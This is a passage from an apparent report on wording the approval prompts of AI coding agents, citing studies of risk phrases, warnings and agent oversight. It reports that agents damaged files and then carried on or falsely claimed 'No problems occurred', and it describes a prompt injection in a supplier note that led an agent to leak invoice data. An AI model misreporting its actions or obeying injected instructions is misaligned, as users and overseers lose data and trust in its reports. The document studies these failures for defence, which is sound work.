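Positive phrasing made people more willing to evacuate but no better at judging when they should. They made more mistakes with positive phrases than with negative ones (37% compared with 28%) but scored more points, because they lost 50 points for failing to evacuate before a landslide and only five for evacuating needlessly. If the penalties had been equal, the negative phrases would have led to higher scores.

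The University of Tokyo's *What's the chance of that?* (2026) similarly reports that people interpret expressions of uncertainty differently, and that positive or negative terms can influence their choices.

A scale should therefore keep to one direction, either positive or negative. If an agent writes "there is a chance" at one level and "it is unlikely" at the next, both the change of direction and the change in likelihood will affect decisions. Positive phrases are better for rare but serious losses, where needless denials do relatively little harm. They may also damage the agent's credibility less when the loss occurs. Dhami and Mandel report that forecasters who had called an event "doubtful" lost more credibility when it happened than those who had given it "a small chance". People also disagree more about the meaning of negative phrases than positive ones.

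### Words, numbers or both

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether people understand a phrase better after seeing its definition. Most of the 1,202 participants, who were from Canada and the United States, saw the scale that NATO uses for intelligence reports, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. The rest saw the scale without the numbers. Everyone then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 threatened civilians would survive, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

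 The results below are for the 902 who saw the numbers.

| Format of the forecast | Best estimate within NATO's range | Answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 40% | 37% |
| Phrase and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Most people who read only the phrase missed the intended range, although they had just seen its definition and could look at it again before answering. Putting the range in the forecast itself helped far more than defining the phrase separately. An agent's maker therefore can't rely on a page of documentation to define "likely" and should put the number in the approval prompt. Adding the phrase to the range made no measurable difference, but the experiment tested what people understood, not what they decided.

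Ranges can also cause problems. Dhami and Mandel report that some people take the upper end of a range as the correct value. In one study, nearly half of the people given a range waited for more information even though waiting was costly. Dhami and Mandel recommend precise numbers for important decisions, but accept that a precise number can misrepresent a problem with many uncertainties. An agent that writes "23%" with no track record to support it would give a false impression of precision. A range is more honest until the agent's developer has checked enough of its warnings against outcomes.

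If people decide differently when a risk is given in words rather than numbers, they may only have misread the words. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) therefore focuses on participants whose own translations of the phrases into percentages matched the percentages the other group saw. A test of approval prompts could do the same by asking people what percentage each phrase means to them.

### Keeping severity separate from likelihood

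The Met Office, Britain's weather service, bases its warning colours on both the likelihood and the severity of the weather's effects. An amber warning can therefore mean that moderate disruption is likely, or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the warning specifies which of the two it means.

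They showed wind warnings to 550 residents of Greater London and of Yorkshire and the Humber. One group saw only the colours, another also read a description of the likelihood and impact, and the rest saw the description with a grid that marked both. The table gives average ratings out of 100 from people who saw the colour alone or the colour with text.

| Warning | Likelihood | Severity | Concern | Trust |
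|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber, colour only | 58 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Amber, likely and moderate | 60 | 56 | 51 | 63 |
| Amber, unlikely but severe | 51 | 52 | 46 | 61 |
| Red, likely and severe | 76 | 75 | 71 | 73 |

"Unlikely but severe" warnings caused the least concern, even less than an amber warning with no explanation. People also rated the severe event as slightly less severe than the moderate one. They seem to have let its low likelihood affect how bad they thought it would be. The red warning described the same level of impact, and people rated it 23 points higher for severity, though its colour probably contributed.

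People also trusted the "unlikely but severe" warning less than the other two warnings with text, but only about two points less than the moderate warning. They trusted it no less than the plain amber warning, so there is little reason to hide the likelihood for fear of losing trust.

The grid helped people keep the unlikely event's severity in mind. Those who saw it rated severity at 60 and their concern at 54, compared with 52 and 46 for those who saw only text. All these figures are ratings of hypothetical warnings, and Taylor and colleagues did not observe what anyone did in a real storm.

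According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the consequences are more severe, even if the events are equally common. "May delete the customer database" could therefore sound more probable than "may delete a temporary file". A number makes the likelihood clearer, and a separate sentence can describe the severity.

Stating likelihood and severity separately also helps the developer choose a response. A 20% chance of losing five hours and a 2% chance of losing 50 hours both mean an average loss of one hour. In the first case, it makes sense to investigate whether the loss will happen before deciding whether to approve the action. In the second, the loss usually won't happen, so making a backup may be more useful than investigating.

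### Danger, warning and caution

Signal words are the single words at the top of many hazard labels. Standards often recommend "danger", "warning" and "caution" for decreasing levels of hazard, but Hellier, Wright and Edworthy (2000) point out in *Investigating the perceived hazard of warning signal words* that research doesn't consistently support this order. Their survey of people in the UK generally supported using signal words to convey hazard, though they wanted more research on the recommended terms.

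A hazard level, such as an amber weather warning, can combine likelihood and severity. A developer who sees "Danger" at the top of an approval prompt can't tell whether a loss is likely, or unlikely but severe. If an agent uses signal words at all, it would be clearer if they marked only severity, for example by reserving "danger" for irreparable losses. A separate phrase below the signal word can then give the likelihood.

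### An illustrative scale for agent actions

The scale below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on users. It assumes, as before, that a needless denial wastes 15 minutes. Each percentage is the chance that the stated loss will happen if the developer approves the migration.

| Likelihood phrase | Range | Example of a severity statement | Rule for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This will delete the live delivery notes." | 99% or more | "There is no backup." | Use only after confirming what the script does and which database it will change. |
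| "This will probably (50–99%) delete the live delivery notes." | 50–99% | "Restoring them would take about five hours." | Recommend denial unless the user wants the deletion. |
| "There is a chance (5–50%) that this will delete the live delivery notes." | 5–50% | "Restoring them would take about five hours." | Say which fact is missing and how to check it quickly. |
| "There is a small chance (0.5–5%) that this will delete the live delivery notes." | 0.5–5% | "There is no backup, and replacing them would take at least 50 hours." | Use only when repairs would take much more than five hours. Offer to make a backup first. |

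The boundaries come from the cost formula. If the damage takes 15 minutes to repair, the developer should deny a deletion when the chance that it is unwanted exceeds 50%, which means when the warning says "probably" or something stronger. For five hours of repairs, the threshold is about 5%, so "a chance" is enough to deny it. For 50 hours, the threshold is about 0.5%, so "a small chance" is enough. The developer can therefore use the severity statement to decide which phrases justify denial, unless a check or a backup removes the danger first.

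All four phrases are positive, and none requires readers to distinguish between "may", "might" and "could". The ranges are wide because narrower ones would rarely change the decision. Once the maker has enough outcomes for a level, it can replace the range with the observed rate, such as "about 20%".

The agent should estimate the probability, and the software should attach the matching phrase. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that language models interpret probability words much as people do, but that their interpretations shift with their prior beliefs about the statement. Fixed phrases prevent the agent from using "a small chance" for 2% in one prompt and 20% in the next.

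In the earlier example with two wordings, the scale would attach "a chance" to the 17 actions with a 42% risk. If the damage took five hours to repair, the other 91 actions, with a 2% risk, would get no warning. The developer would approve those 91 and spend about nine hours on repairs, whereas denying them all would lose about 22 hours to needless denials.

If the damage took 50 hours to repair, those 91 prompts would include the phrase "a small chance". Approving them all would then lose about 90 hours, and denying them all would still lose about 22. But if a backup took two minutes to make and an hour to restore, backing up before each of the 91 actions and then approving it would take about five hours in total, including the restores.

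## Stating the consequence and the evidence for it

The phrases in the scale above describe how likely a loss is once the agent has identified it. But many approval prompts show only a command, which was one of the problems behind the 290 reports of file damage analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

### Why a command is not enough

A command's length is a poor guide to its effect. In one example from the paper, OpenAI's Codex asked to run a long line of code that checked for a file, edited it and then searched it. The只 edit would only replace one word in that file. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that editing tool, which would have let the agent edit other files later without approval. The much shorter "python3 setup.py", mentioned earlier, could do anything its script contained.

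The same command can have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which developers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one of the paper's two projects, the command deletes only the temporary files, while in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history.

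People who delegate work may not care much about commands. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said the commands didn't matter as long as the AI achieved the end goal. A prompt that describes the result is closer to what such a person is thinking about.

A bare command often doesn't show how far the damage could spread or whether anyone could repair it. Of the reports of actual damage or demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent, and 31% were easy to repair.

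### What people say they weigh

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant a request that only read files, and 81% were more willing when the request had clear limits. They also cared whether the request fitted the task. In interviews, people also considered whether they could undo an action. One interviewee was wary of all deletions and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

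Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how. They would reserve stronger warnings, or a second confirmation, for actions that are hard to reverse. This advice is based on what people said they consider, which may differ from what would improve their decisions.

Yan's experiment suggests that naming a type of consequence isn't enough. Some participants wrote rules for an agent based on everyday consequences, such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, they set most of these rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them as prompts. They then blocked less overreach than people who approved every action individually, and most of the overreach went ahead because a person had approved it. "Deletes data" could mean deleting a temporary file or a customer table, so the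 reader still has to find out which.

### Four approval prompts compared

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more specific information helps when an action looks harmless alone but completes something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

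The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts:

- a short description of the action
- the exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient
- the exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time
- the same facts as the third prompt, organised around a statement of the consequence

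The consequence statement in the invoice example was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Participants could open the relevant log entries, which were highlighted. The statement did not label the action a violation, so participants still had to compare the action with the restriction.

Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions, for a total of 960 decisions. The table also reports d′, which measures how well people separated harmful actions from harmless ones, and c, which is higher when people need more evidence before denying an action.

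| Prompt | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts with consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

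From the first prompt to the last, participants became better at recognising harmful actions (higher d′) and readier to deny any action, harmful or safe (lower c). The second change accounts for much of the fall in unsafe approvals. If c had fallen to 0.19 while d′ stayed at 1.26, unsafe approvals would still have dropped to about 33%, but needless denials would have risen from 8% to 21% instead of the observed 14%.

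The evidence is also stronger for the change in c than for the change in d′. If the decisions were independent, the 0.52 rise in d′ would have a margin of error of about 0.54, and the 0.57 fall in c would have a margin of about 0.27. The true margins are wider because each person made 12 of the decisions. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that fuller prompts make people more cautious, but only suggestive evidence that they make people more discerning.

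### Adding facts and organising them

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first prompt and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers organised the same facts around the consequence. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, they estimated that organising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so organising the facts may have made no difference.

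Adding facts could help less in ordinary use. Participants were reviewing scenarios that the researchers had written, and the first two prompts left out the user's restriction. A person who gave the agent that restriction an hour earlier might remember it without help. The third prompt added both the restriction and the log, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

The typical decision was about five seconds faster with the consequence statement than with the log. Participants also answered slightly more questions about the situation correctly (82% compared with 77%), though this difference could be due to chance. They found both the consequence statement and the log much more demanding than the short description.

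When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the statement made no difference, and participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too brief for such cases, and that people may need to see how each file led to the next. Thirty decisions are too few to be conclusive.

The participants were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Half of the actions were harmful, so if both mistakes were equally bad, the best c was again 0 and all four groups were too willing to approve.

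The shop's developer would face a different mix. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer makes each kind of mistake as often as the volunteers did and that, as before, a needless denial loses 15 minutes and an unsafe approval loses five hours.

| Hours lost per 1,000 prompts | 1% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 48 | 567 |
| Consequence statement | 47 | 270 |

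Reading 1,000 of the longer prompts would take nearly five hours more than reading the short ones. If 1% of actions are harmful, that is more than the hour the longer prompts save, unless the developer also learns to approve more readily. If 20% are harmful, they save almost 300 hours, far more than the extra reading takes. A full consequence statement therefore makes most sense for the few risky actions that remain after automatic review.

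### Who should supply the facts

The damage reports show that an agent's own account can be unreliable. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% gave a false account of what had happened. One claimed "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These figures come from cases that people found bad enough to report, so they don't measure how often agents are wrong in general.

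About 63% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and 58% wanted a permanent record of agents' actions. One interviewee had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

The consequence statements in Hossain and colleagues' design come from software that the agent can't edit. It records each tool the agent uses, with the exact inputs and effects, and tracks which data went into each file. It never reads the agent's own description. If the action changes after the person reviews it, the software checks it again.

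In a separate test without human participants, this software examined 120 points at which an agent was about to break a user's restriction. It caught 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It also raised five false alerts in 120 harmless cases. Two further tests used the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, of which the complete system caught 69:

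- When the researchers removed parts of the record, it caught 51.
- When it had the full record but could not compare actions with the user's restriction, it caught only 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15.

A generic alert about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking an action against what the user actually asked for.

A record of past actions can't show what a new script will do. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, therefore runs each command in a sealed copy of the project with no network access. It then gives a summary of the effects to a language model, which decides whether to keep them or restore the earlier state.

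Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command would delete or overwrite an important file. They paired each task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. They also tested the reviewing model with only the conversation and command, and with those plus its own prediction of the effects, made after reading the relevant files.

| Information given to the reviewer | Harmful tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
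|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| With predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| With observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced the damage but didn't help the reviewer approve the harmless counterparts, most of which it still blocked. Observed effects nearly eliminated those mistakes. A person might respond differently but faces the same difficulty. A warning that a script might delete something is a reason for caution, while a list of the files it deleted in a trial can also show that the script is safe.

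One task resembles the shop's migration. The user asked for a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic reviewer allowed it. In Caper's trial run, the database file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

"The database file shrank by 12 kilobytes" would be a poor warning because people can't tell from it what was lost. Someone has to work out that the change means three tables are gone, and the agent is often well placed to do that. It makes sense for the software to supply the action, the items affected and the observed changes, and for the agent to explain why they matter. The prompt should mark which parts are the agent's interpretation and link them to the software's record.

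Trial runs also have limits. Caper can restore only what is inside its sealed copy, so it can't safely test a change to a remote database or take back a message. A script may behave differently in the real run, for example because it depends on the date or can detect that it is in a trial. The shop's agent could run the migration on a copy of the database, but success there wouldn't show which database the real command would change.

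### Clearer displays and false confidence

Organising an agent's account more clearly can make people more confident in its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge a web-search agent's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person used the agent's ordinary log, with text and screenshots, and a second display that added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the log.

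People found errors faster with the clearer display than with the ordinary log, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 77% compared with 73%. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the clearer display only because people rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the ordinary log. With so few people, the size of any effect is very uncertain, but there is no sign that the clearer display helped them catch more wrong answers.

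The checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem 100% confident. An approval prompt with a tick beside "Backup made" would have the same weakness if the agent supplied the tick. A safer prompt would have the software find the backup file and show its date.

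In an earlier study in the same paper, people recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart summarising the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of its requirements and assumptions. The two summaries were used for different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. However, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain one bad step, such as connecting to the wrong database.

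Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. In another task, the agent assumed that the user lived outside Washington state when it calculated the price of aquarium passes, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Agents often have to make assumptions to finish their work. If an approval prompt states these assumptions, the person can correct them before the action runs.

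### Consequence statements in clinical alerts

Advice on clinical alerts also favours naming the consequence. In *Alerts for community pharmacist-provided medication therapy management*, Snyder, Jaynes and colleagues (2019) had three design specialists and a pharmacist rate 24 alerts that pharmacists see when they review a patient's medicines. Safety alerts consistently explained what might happen if the pharmacist ignored them, but most other types did not.

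They recommend that every alert include such a statement. For example, an alert that a patient "needs additional drug therapy" could explain that a high-risk patient who isn't taking a statin to lower cholesterol is more likely to have a heart attack or stroke. They also want the alert to include the evidence needed for the decision, such as laboratory results and drugs the patient has already tried, so that pharmacists don't have to remember it from another screen.

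Snyder and colleagues did not test the new wording on pharmacists. They cite an earlier simulation in which a redesign based on similar principles reduced prescribing errors, but the effect of such a redesign can't be attributed to the consequence statement alone. Their statin example also omits the size of the increase in risk, which a pharmacist would need to weigh that risk against side effects.

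### Rewriting a poor warning

Suppose the shop's agent drafts this warning before running its migration: "This migration may affect customer data. Continue?" The developer can't tell what would change, how bad it would be or how to find out. The table shows how to build a better warning one part at a time, with a suitable source for each.

| Part | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | "Run migrate_orders.py, as part of 'tidy up the order system'." | The recorded command and the user's own words |
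| Object and number affected | "In a trial on the test copy, this erased the delivery notes on 8,214 orders." | The recorded trial |
| Effect | "On the live database, this would erase customers' instructions on where to leave parcels." | The agent's interpretation |
| Reversibility | "Restoring last night's backup would take about five hours. Notes added today would be lost." | The backup's date and the time taken by an earlier restore |
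| Likelihood | "There is a chance (5–50%) that this will delete the live delivery notes." | The agent's estimate, with a phrase chosen by the software |
| What is unknown | "I couldn't read the setting that names the database." | The recorded failure to read it |
| How to check | "Open DATABASE_URL. The test copy's address ends in '-test'." | The project's configuration guide |

The first part quotes the developer's request because "tidy up the order system" doesn't mention delivery notes. If the developer had asked the agent to remove them, the deletion would be the purpose of the action and might need no warning.

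The warning identifies the test copy as the source of the number, because the live database may contain more orders. The statement about the backup is also specific, because the shorter "You can undo this" could reassure the developer without mentioning the five hours of work or the loss of today's notes.

The parts don't have to appear in the order in which the agent gathers them. Snyder and colleagues advise putting critical information first and keeping statements short. The finished warning could therefore begin with the possible loss and the quickest way to rule it out:

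> There is a chance (5–50%) that running migrate_orders.py, as part of "tidy up the order system", will delete the live delivery notes. I couldn't read DATABASE_URL, the setting that names the database. You can open it to check whether the address ends in "-test", which would mean it is the test copy. On the live database, the script would erase customers' instructions on where to leave parcels. Restoring last night's backup would take about five hours, and notes added today would be lost. In a trial on the test copy, the script erased the notes on 8,214 orders.

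Nobody has tested this warning on users. It is much longer than the original, and a developer who saw one like it on every prompt would probably stop reading them. The agent's maker could show the first two paragraphs by default and let the developer open the rest, although some developers would then approve without seeing how long a repair would take.

The agent could also ask for permission to read the setting. If the setting names the test copy, the developer doesn't need a warning. If it names the live database, the agent can leave out the likelihood range and the instructions for checking, and write: "This will delete the delivery notes from the live database. Restoring last night's backup would take about five hours, and notes added today would be lost."

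## Removing phrases that change approvals without informing

An agent could add "I will keep your customers' data safe" to the finished warning about the shop's migration. This sentence might persuade the developer to approve, but the developer would learn nothing from it, because an agent that had mistaken the live database for the test copy would write the same thing.

Studies of phone permissions and browser warnings show that wording or layout can change people's decisions a lot, even when it contains no information about the danger.

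### Reassurance in phone permission requests

In *The Power of Words* (2025), Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel studied how phone apps explain their requests for access to, for example, the camera. They sorted 720 sentences from popular Android apps by what each one contained. About 30% gave no reason for the request, and another 12% gave only a vague one.

They then built 320 wordings from these parts. Each wording combined:

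- one of four permissions (camera, location, microphone or storage)
- one of five openings: "You need to allow", "Please allow", "We need", "We would like", or an impersonal form such as "Camera permission is needed"
- a specific function, such as scanning documents, or a vague one, such as helping the app "to work correctly"
- a statement of what the app could do with access, or of what it could not do without it
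- one of three extra sentences, or none

In an online experiment, 960 people each imagined having just installed four apps, and allowed or denied one request from each app. This gave 3,840 decisions, or 12 per wording.

The plainest wording was impersonal and vague, with no extra sentence: "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." People approved about 64% of these requests, which is odds of 1.76 approvals for every denial. An odds ratio is the number by which a change in wording multiplies those odds. The guarantee had an odds ratio of 1.43, which raises the odds to about 2.5 and the approval rate to 72%.

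| Change to the plainest wording | Odds ratio | Approximate share allowing | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 64% | – |
| Add "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" | 1.43 | 72% | Yes |
| Add "You can change permissions from device settings anytime" | 1.28 | 69% | Yes |
| Name the specific function | 1.12 | 66% | No |
| Add "For more information, see the privacy policy on our website" | 1.07 | 65% | No |
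| Open with "We would like" | 0.71 | 56% | Yes |

The percentages are approximate because they describe a person with average privacy concerns and experience. Wording, privacy concerns and experience together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's decisions.

The guarantee raised approvals more than any other phrase, although participants had no evidence that it was true. Naming the function gave them a relevant fact but did not clearly change their decisions. Elbitar and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

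They suspect that "We would like" lowered approvals because polite wording makes a permission sound optional, but the evidence is thin. The clear difference was between "We would like" and the impersonal opening. "We need", which is not polite, had an odds ratio of 0.80, so writing in the app's voice may have mattered as much as politeness. "Please allow" is also polite but had no clear effect.

All the requests appeared when the imaginary app opened, whereas an agent usually asks in the middle of a task. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), which reports an earlier experiment with 473 people, found that adding an explanation raised approvals more when the app opened than when the person was using the relevant feature. Reassurance in an agent's prompts may therefore have a weaker effect than the table suggests.

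### More approvals, right or wrong

The guarantee raised approvals by about eight percentage points. But the apps were imaginary and never did anything with the data, so the experiment can't show whether the extra approvals were good decisions or mistakes.

Suppose the shop's developer starts with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, as in the earlier example. The agent then adds a guarantee to every prompt, which multiplies the developer's odds of approving by 1.43 for both kinds of action.

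| | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved | 16% | 21% |
| Harmless actions denied | 16% | 12% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.2 |

Only c has changed. If 1% of actions are harmful and each mistake wastes as much time as before, the guarantee would save about eight hours per 1,000 prompts, because this developer was denying actions too readily. If each repair took 50 hours, the guarantee would waste about 17 hours. In the first case, an agent's maker could save the same time without the false assurance by asking for approval less often.

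The effect is worse if the agent offers reassurance mainly when it has overlooked a danger. If the guarantee appeared only on harmful actions, the developer would approve 21% of them and still deny 16% of the harmless ones, which would lower d′ to about 1.8.

Elbitar and colleagues recommend guarantees, but only when the app keeps them and has a legally binding privacy policy. They warn that malicious developers could exploit the phrases that worked, and they want app stores to check guarantees before publishing an app. An agent's maker can similarly use software to check some of the agent's claims before the prompt appears.

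The reminder that people can change a permission was true on the phones in the study, but a change affects only future access. Switching off an app's access to photos doesn't retrieve the photos it has already copied. Elbitar and colleagues also cite research showing that people rarely go back to change a permission. The shop's developer could withdraw the agent's access to the database the next morning, but that would not restore the delivery notes.

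### Feeling informed

After each decision, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well informed they felt. The sentence that pointed to a privacy policy raised this rating by 0.11 points, although it contained no facts about the request and no link. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and participants may have assumed they could read the policy in real life. Elbitar and colleagues still found the result somewhat worrying.

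The decision itself made a much larger difference to how informed people felt. Those who allowed access felt better informed than those who denied it, by 1.08 points. A company that chose its wording by asking users how informed they felt could therefore favour phrases that win approval. Training that rewards approval would favour the same phrases.

Questions with right answers are a better test of whether a warning informs people. For example, a tester could ask the shop's developer which database the migration will change and what will be lost if it is the live one.

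### Browser warnings in ordinary use

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used reports from Chrome and Firefox to examine people's real decisions after 25.4 million security warnings. The table shows how often they continued to the site despite the warning.

| Subject of the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| A site that could infect the computer | 7% | 23% |
| A site that could trick people into revealing passwords | 9% | 18% |
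| A connection that may not be private | 33% | 70% |

These rates contradicted the common belief that people ignore nearly all security warnings. But the 70% is hard to interpret, because connection warnings often result from a badly configured website rather than an attack, so many of the people who continued may have been right. Still, 47% of them decided within 1.5 seconds.

People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's connection warnings. Users could just as easily miss a fact behind a link in an approval prompt, so the main text should include anything the decision depends on.

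Some people seem to respond to specific facts. Chrome's main warning text described the particular fault with a site's certificate, the file a site uses to prove its identity. People continued after 82% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, where the fault appeared only in a later window, the type of fault made little difference. Akhawe and Felt suggest that Firefox try moving this information into its main warning. The comparison between the browsers is weak, however, because most people who reached Firefox's later window had already decided to continue.

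### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's connection warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted people to understand the threat, the data at risk and the chance of a false alarm (comprehension). If that failed, they wanted people to follow the warning and leave the site (adherence).

The old warning explained that the computer did not trust the site's certificate. The new one began "Your connection is not private" and said attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit cards. It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced".

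In separate surveys, the new text improved understanding only slightly. When people had to choose between two possible dangers, 49% of those who saw the new text correctly chose a hacker reading their email, compared with 38% of those who saw the old text. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. When the warning concerned a bank's website, just 18% of people with either text recognised that only their bank statements were at risk. Most thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

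A field experiment with about 4,000 to 5,000 warnings per version separated the effect of the text from that of the design.

| Text | Design | People who left the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New | 58.3% |

The new text alone made a difference of 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The new text also made the button for continuing slightly larger, which may have offset some of the text's effect. The design added another 26 points without telling people anything more about the danger. If the design affected responses to real attacks and false alarms equally, it lowered c by about 0.7 and left d′ unchanged.

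Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the extra departures were correct. Similarly, a developer who enlarged an agent's "Deny" button and saw denials double would not know how many of the extra denials were correct.

### What has changed since

The 70% rate is for a warning that Chrome no longer uses. After Google released the new design in August 2014, the share of people who left rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

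Browser makers also reconsidered how often to repeat a warning. In 2013, Chrome showed the connection warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered a person's decision by default. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) reported that eight major browsers had four different policies, and tested six policies in the field. The paper argues that repeating a warning the user believes is false makes the browser less trustworthy without improving security, but that one mistaken decision should not be permanent.

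Even with better designs, people still needed to understand the situation. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had responded to real warnings. People followed or ignored the warnings for many reasons, which depended on the context. Contrary to older research, no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The researchers concluded that further improvement would require correcting many smaller misunderstandings.

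One such misunderstanding is that a familiar website is safe despite a warning. In *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014), Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed 3.9 million Chrome warnings about sites that could infect a computer. People ignored 25% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13% of those about new sites. In a follow-up survey, participants said a well-known site was unlikely to be dangerous, so the warning was probably a mistake. They did not seem to realise that attackers can take over a reputable site. A developer who has run many safe migrations could similarly dismiss an accurate warning about the next one, and an agent that called the migration "routine" would encourage the mistake.

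### Formal language

A formal tone can also make a prompt more persuasive without adding facts. In *How Language Formality in Security and Privacy Interfaces Impacts Intended Compliance*, Stokes, August and colleagues (2023) asked 512 volunteers to rate prompts from large technology companies, such as requests to choose a stronger password. Each extra point of formality on a five-point scale went with a 0.55-point rise in stated intention to comply.

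This is weak evidence about behaviour. People were told to consider tone when they answered "How likely would you be to follow this prompt, based on its tone?", and they didn't have to act on their answers. The prompts also differed in content. "Use at least 8 characters" scored 2.3 for formality and 3.7 for intention. A longer version, which explained that a strong password would help keep the account safe, scored 3.0 and 4.0. The added reason could account for the difference.

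The results for tone were also inconsistent. After adjusting for rated formality and other differences, Stokes and colleagues found that people were less inclined to follow professional prompts than authoritative ones, and more inclined to follow casual ones. This evidence doesn't support a simple rule to write more formally.

The prompts in the study mostly gave sound security advice, so persuading more people to follow them would usually help. But an approval prompt contains both a request to act and a warning against acting. Formal wording might increase approvals if it made the request sound more official, or increase denials if it made the warning sound more serious. Either way, it would not help the developer identify the database.

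### When steering people is enough

Many designers of browser warnings would accept, in some cases, that people obey a warning without understanding it. Akhawe and Felt argue that nearly everyone should heed warnings about infected or deceptive sites, because false alarms are rare. Almuhimedi and colleagues likewise wanted nobody to ignore warnings about infected sites. A person who leaves such a site is safe whether or not they know how the infection works.

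The cost figures used earlier support this argument. The table applies them to three ways of responding to 100 warnings. The last row assumes the reader can judge the flagged actions with a d′ of 2 and uses the best criterion.

| Hours lost per 100 warnings | 8 warnings true | 67 warnings true | 95 warnings true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 40 | 335 | 475 |
| Deny every action | 23 | 8 | 1 |
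| Judge each action | 9 | 7 | 1 |

When 95 warnings are true, understanding them saves almost no time compared with denying everything. When only eight are true, it saves 14 hours, and pushing the reader to deny would lose that time. The middle column is close to the earlier estimate for Claude Code's first automatic reviewer, and with these time losses, steering people towards denial would be reasonable there too.

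For an agent, three conditions should hold before a prompt steers people towards denial:

- A check outside the agent triggers the warning, and past results show that such warnings are nearly always right, or right often enough given the costs.
- The user has not asked for the consequence. Hardly anyone wants an infected computer, but a developer may well want to delete an old table.
- Denying the action is safe. Leaving a website changes nothing, but stopping a migration halfway could leave the database unusable.

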